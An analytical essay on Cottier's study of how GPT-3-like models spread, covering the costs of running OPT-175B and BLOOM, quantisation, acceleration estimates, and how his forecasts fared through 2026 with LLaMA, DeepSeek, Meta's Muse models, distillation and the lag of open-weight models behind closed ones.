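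Other findings in Cottier's study do not depend on OPT-175B's quality. Gopher surpassed GPT-3 within seven months. Cottier was 85% confident that the developers of GPT-3-like models were companies with more than $10 million in capital, or their partners. His estimates of what it takes to run a model with 175 billion weights are also unaffected, because those costs depend on the model's size.

### The cost of running a copy

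Cottier calculated that a person could run BLOOM on a rented server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s for $10 an hour, or $240 a day, with a commitment of at least three months. Running continuously, the server would produce about 200 million tokens a day, or 150 million English words. OpenAI charged two cents per thousand tokens, so the same output would have cost $4,000 through its API.

A private copy made sense mainly for people who wanted a great deal of text or could not do their work through an API. At OpenAI's price, $240 bought 12 million tokens, or about nine million words. Anyone who needed less than that in a day would have paid less by using the API, and would have had a better model and no server to maintain.

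He then estimated that 5,000 people in the world had the skills to do this, with a range of 100 to 45,000. He started from the two million computer science graduates in the American workforce and scaled this up to the world's population. He kept the top 1%, and then the 1% of that group who he guessed had studied the relevant machine learning and still remembered it. He assumed that even these people might need three months of full-time work. He based the upper limit on BLOOM's download count, about 15,000 a month for three months.

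A reader replied that he had got Galactica-120B, a Meta model about two thirds as large, running through Hugging Face's software in about five hours for $10. This is a strong objection because Cottier had estimated how many people had a certain education, while the difficulty depended mostly on software that others had already written. One skilled volunteer does not show how many people could do the same, but his five hours are hard to reconcile with three months. The same reader agreed that far fewer people would want to run such a model. Cottier himself estimated that between 10 and 1,000 people would ever learn to run BLOOM and use it independently.

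The hardware requirement was also falling. The memory needed for a model's weights is their number multiplied by the space that each one takes up. For BLOOM's 176 billion weights:

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte processors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 704 gigabytes | 9 |
| 16 (as released) | 352 gigabytes | 5 |
| 8 | 176 gigabytes | 3 |
| 4 | 88 gigabytes | 2 |
| 3 | 66 gigabytes | 1 |

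These are minimums, because a working model also needs memory for the text it is processing. OPT-175B's figures are almost the same.

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which rounds the weights and can make the model worse. In August 2022 a method called LLM.int8() cut both models to eight bits with almost no loss of accuracy by keeping the small share of unusually large values at 16 bits. BLOOM already supported eight-bit use by the time Cottier's study appeared. In October another method, GPTQ, compressed each model to three or four bits in about four hours on one processor, adjusting the remaining weights to make up for the rounding error in those already done. Quality fell very little at four bits and somewhat more at three. A single 80-gigabyte A100 could then hold a model for which Cottier had budgeted eight of them.

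Smaller models needed even less hardware. The version of LLaMA with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, without compression, and runs on one V100, the kind of processor OpenAI used thousands of to train GPT-3.

### Deployment on a large scale

Cottier also asked whether the cost of running a model would prevent its large-scale use. He estimated that a disinformation campaign producing as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year would spend $160,000 on computing ($88,000 to $260,000) if it ran BLOOM on rented processors. A coding assistant for a million software developers would cost about $2 million a year ($260,000 to $8.4 million). From these cases, he estimated that the largest worthwhile deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost about 20% as much as developing one (10% to 68%).

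On February 25, 2023, Cottier withdrew the general claim that deployment costs less in total than development. He now thought that the most commercially successful models used much more compute in deployment than in development. Meta had reported that about 70% of its AI infrastructure's power capacity went to running models, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. Google had reported that about 60% of its machine-learning energy went to running models. Energy use is closely related to compute, though not the same.

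Cottier still thought that training was the greater barrier, because a developer must pay for nearly all of it before there is a model to use. A deployment can start with one server and grow with its revenue. Someone who downloads open weights avoids the large initial payment and can buy only as much running time as they need. The reversal also doesn't change the disinformation estimate much, because that campaign is far smaller than a successful commercial service.

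### How much the releases sped up AI

Before May 2022, developers got the weights of a GPT-3-like model mainly through incremental research, which meant slightly changing the published method and training their own model. OPT-175B made open publication the main route. Cottier reasoned that more people could get OPT-175B's weights than had ever worked on building a GPT-3-like model.

Cottier estimated that the two releases together would advance language models' performance on particular tasks by only half a month (zero to two months). He expected wide access to at least double relevant research, since many more people could try out prompts and fine-tuning. But other models were becoming available around the same time, and researchers could already do much of this work through APIs. He also doubted that BLOOM would teach them much about how such models behave that they couldn't learn from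 GPT-3.

Cottier expected the releases to have almost no effect on the training of more advanced models. Google and DeepMind already had better models and their own training software. To go further they needed processors, data and engineers, which another company's finished weights did not provide. He was 90% confident that the training code released with OPT-175B, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B would speed up the leading developers' next large models by no more than a month.

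Training code mattered more to smaller groups. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner (with a range of one to six months) and Meta would have finished OPT-175B two weeks sooner (one to six weeks).

Cottier estimated that news of GPT-3 had a far larger effect than the later release of weights. He thought this news sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months (1 to 18 months). Past trends in training compute suggested that a model of GPT-3's size had arrived about 11 months early. Geoffrey Irving said that GPT-3 gave DeepMind's existing plans "an organizational push", while Iulia Turc did not think it had surprised leading researchers.

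None of these effects can be observed directly, because nobody knows what the laboratories would have done otherwise. Google searches, however, give some evidence of how the news spread. Searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak for six weeks after the paper came out, then rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with access to OpenAI's API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software.

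## Forecasts and events, 2023 to 2026

Cottier believed that before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind had mainly lacked the knowledge that such a model was worth building. His policy proposals follow from this, and they deal less with model weights than one might expect from a study of open releases. In the summary that Rethink Priorities published, he ranked what a developer can release by how much the harm from publishing it matters. Insights about methods came first, training data second, and trained models third, ahead of software tools and training code.

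### Proposals and forecasts

Cottier thought that people who wanted to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities should concentrate on computing power. He expected progress to go on depending on it, and it looked easier to control than data or ideas. Others had already written about how to do this, so he made proposals for the rest:

- Developers should stop publishing large new datasets. An owner could instead offer structured access to the data, letting others train models on it without giving them a copy.
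- Leading laboratories should spend more on the security of their research.
- Their staff should discuss in private which key methods to keep to themselves. Cottier gave a 20% chance (1% to 50%) that such talks would lead them to publish one fewer insight a year as important as DeepMind's formula for model size and training text.

He called these ideas probably worth carrying out, but wanted further study first. He also generally favoured structured access for models at or beyond the state of the art.

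His forecasts date from December 2022. He was 70% confident that the three leading developers, whoever they were, would be more closed on average in each later year than they were then. He was also 70% confident that for the next five years at least one developer would be able to match the best models within a year and would want to spread capabilities deliberately. He was 80% confident that groups with fewer resources would stay frustrated enough to create demand for such releases. If the last two claims are independent, the chance of both is 56%. He thought deliberate releases would more likely than not shrink substantially after the five years, which end in December 2027, because either the leaders would be out of reach or the developers who could keep up would decide that publishing had become too risky.

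### The leading laboratories

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training compute, all of which the GPT-3 paper had given. Cottier had found such details in the papers on all nine models he studied. He thought laboratories had a strong incentive to publish them, partly because good researchers want credit for their work, but OpenAI withheld them for its best model within three months of his study.

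The leading developers were already withholding their best weights in 2022, so they could become more closed mainly by disclosing less about their methods. *Open-source Language Models* (Huang, 2023) found that large companies were moving in this direction, usually citing safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still kept their most advanced models closed in 2026, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026).

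In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. The model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 141 on an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates from many benchmarks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later without its weights, scored 150. The open model was roughly level with o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had started selling in January. Google similarly publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its Gemini models closed. Cottier's forecast has therefore held for the leaders' best models, though they have also released weaker models openly.

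### From LLaMA to DeepSeek

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied, much as it had with OPT-175B. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. Cottier's study, published three months before the leak, had left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered so far. That was a fair description of 2020 to 2022, but the LLaMA leak made it out of date.

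LLaMA was a much more attractive file to leak than OPT-175B because it performed better and needed far less hardware. Within days of the leak, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta then loosened access. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed commercial use by all but the very largest companies.

Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024. Its largest version had 405 billion weights, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 120 times GPT-3's. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI judged that it matched the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

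Chinese companies then took over most of the work of developing open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with about a sixth of the estimated training compute. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai also published strong models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than any Western one, excluding two American models announced that week.

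Deliberate releases by capable developers have continued for four of the forecast's five years. The forecast was less accurate about speed. No open-weight model matched GPT-4 within a year, and Meta, which Cottier had named as a candidate, took 16 months. He had also expected better-resourced developers to respond to the complaints of poorer ones, but commercial motives probably mattered at least as much. According to Nolan, Llama gave Meta influence over the industry, while its rivals earned more by selling access.

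These events fit poorly with Cottier's emphasis on computing power. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet Chinese companies became the main source of open weights. This shows that a developer a few months behind the leader can manage with far less computing power than the leader used. The controls may still have had an effect, since the Chinese companies might have done even better with more chips.

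### Meta's Muse models

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. The Next Web (2026) described this as a break with the Llama series, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. In August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a set of small models, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In September it launched version 1.3. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it would open that version.

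Meta released the promised weights on October 15, announcing them in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Days earlier, Meta had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights.

The licence is stricter than the word "open" suggests. According to Lambert's summary, products must display the words "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of forbidden uses, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement. The terms also cover the model's output and anything built from it. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

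Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, more than four times as many as BLOOM, but uses only 42 billion of them to process each token. It therefore needs much more memory than BLOOM but only about a quarter of the arithmetic per token. At four bits per weight it would occupy 408 gigabytes, and Meta advertises it for use on a high-end Apple desktop computer.

Neither of the two reasons Cottier gave for an eventual decline has stopped these releases yet. There are some signs of one of them, worry about risk. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it opened. But Meta's pattern of withholding its newest model and publishing an older one also makes sense as a business decision, which was not one of Cottier's reasons.

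### Distillation

A developer distils a model by training another one on its outputs. Distillation is not among the four routes in Cottier's study, which are open publication, replication, incremental research, and multiple discovery, in which two groups have the same idea independently. Distillation requires only API access to the stronger model, not its weights or a description of how its developer built it.

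Huang was already discussing the idea in August 2023 under the name "model imitation". One of her examples was Vicuna, which academics made by using eight processors to fine-tune LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. She thought the technique might lower the compute barrier, but noted that researchers still disagreed about its merits.

According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation. Distillation is also an ordinary technique within a company. Meta, for example, trained Muse Glimmer on the output of its own larger model, Muse Spark.

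Distillation weakens the case for structured access, which Cottier had endorsed. An API keeps the weights private, but a competitor can train a model on its outputs. The developer can still limit how much a customer generates and close suspicious accounts. Developers seldom disclose where their training data came from, so it is hard to say how much of the recent progress in open models comes from distillation.

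### Public models after BLOOM

Apertus, released in September 2025, is the clearest successor to BLOOM. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the training data, which goes further than BigScience could with BLOOM's 498 training datasets.

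BigScience and Apertus organised their work differently. A working-group leader at BigScience told Huang that progress had been slow because so many volunteers took part that no one felt the project was theirs. Apertus came from a few institutions with their own staff and machine.

By the rule of six operations per weight per token, Apertus took about 6.3E+24 FLOP to train. That is 16 times as much as BLOOM, but less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was released two and a half years before Apertus. BLOOM, by contrast, had used somewhat more compute than GPT-3. Publicly funded developers have kept BigScience's interest in languages and documentation, but they no longer train at the scale of the leading companies.

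### How far open models are behind

Open models took 23 months to match GPT-3, if one accepts OPT-175B as its equal, and about 16 months to match GPT-4, counting to Llama 3.1. Later estimates of the lag are much shorter. The table includes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and several headline results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

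| Estimate | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 23 months | Announcement of OPT-175B |
| GPT-4 | 16 months | Release of Llama 3.1 405B |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months | General index, average since January 2023 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | General index, average since January 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking tasks |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months | Questions about photos of furniture assembly |
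| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Cybersecurity index |

The apparent collapse and partial recovery in the table come mostly from differences in method. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 figures each measure how long the response to one unusually large advance took. Epoch AI's averages also cover periods when the closed leaders were barely ahead, including the weeks in 2024 when Llama 3.1 had caught up completely.

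The two averages were also calculated differently. For October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open models took to reach each level of the index and got an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. For May 2026, it calculated for each day the age of the most recent closed model that the best open model had plausibly matched. The average rose to four months, which is well within the earlier interval.

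The estimated lag depends more on what counts as matching. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores could be due to chance. By this test, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after 14 months, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126, two months before Llama 3.1 came out. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score in its 2026 analysis, the lag would have been six months instead of four.

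Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones has halved with each era of language models. By their count, open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months, and Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents, after 4.8 months. Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the researchers chose the eras, models and benchmarks. The July 2024 date also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that an open model had matched GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, by May 2024.

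Open models show a longer lag on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks estimated the lag at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Questions from public tests can end up in the training data, and developers can practise on similar tasks. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models plausibly do this more aggressively. Part of the difference may come from the testing itself, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work less well than the originals.

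All these estimates count from release dates, so they miss models that laboratories have finished but not released, as happened with DeepMind's Gopher. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was complete 218 days before OpenAI launched it. Release dates are enough for predicting when a capability will become freely available, but an estimate of how far ahead the leading laboratories are should add several months.

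The cybersecurity figures are also hard to combine. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's figure three months later is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests and a newer open model, so it is not evidence that the gap has widened again.

### Arguments from the precedents

OPT-175B and BLOOM play a small part in the policy debate. Huang used both as case studies but explicitly took no position on whether openness is good. The best-known policy papers do not base their main arguments on either model. AISI mentions neither, and Nolan begins the history of Meta's openness with Llama in 2023.

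The best-supported argument for openness is that it helps research. People used the two models to study how networks represent grammar, to measure energy use and to develop compression methods that made later models cheaper to run. Huang also counts the practical knowledge in Meta's training log as a benefit. Although AISI is concerned about misuse, it says some of its own safety research needs open weights. OPT-175B and BLOOM were both less capable than the best models when they were released, so this evidence does not show that researchers need the weights of the most capable model available.

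Supporters can also point out that nobody has traced a major harm to either model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine, and found too little evidence to answer for most kinds of misuse. In 2022 the added risk from BLOOM was probably small, because a propagandist could pay OpenAI for a better model and not have to run a server. The lack of visible harm is weaker evidence that the risk was small, because nobody can monitor private copies.

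No one could have learned how dangerous the open models of 2026 would be by watching what people did with BLOOM, which failed most of the short programming problems in BigScience's tests. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model did not finish, but it got as far as a leading closed model from the previous November. Real attacks would be harder, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.

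Seger, Dreksler and colleagues anticipated this problem in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had served software well but argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a middle position in its 2024 report on open weights, finding too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time but recommending that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

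Another argument for openness, supported by the record since 2020, is that keeping a model closed only delays the spread of its capabilities. But a delay has some value if people use it. AISI describes the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months is enough to patch a browser but probably not enough to replace a hospital's old equipment. A short delay also reduces the harm any one developer does by publishing, if someone else would soon have released an equally good model, but the developer cannot be sure of that and cannot take the weights back.

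People disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has the stronger case for organisations that are slow to update their systems. Delangue's example matters for organisations whose skilled staff can run an open model on private data without sending it to another company.

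In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argues instead that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should compete with Chinese ones. OPT-175B's safety record has little bearing on that. Meta also had an interest in making this argument, because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Meta's gated release of OPT-175B got a large model to hundreds of institutions. LLaMA, which many people wanted and could run at home, leaked despite the same kind of restrictions. This is only one case, and a developer with fewer recipients and better security might do better. But any one of hundreds of recipients can make the weights public, so a developer should not send them to that many applicants unless it could accept their open release.
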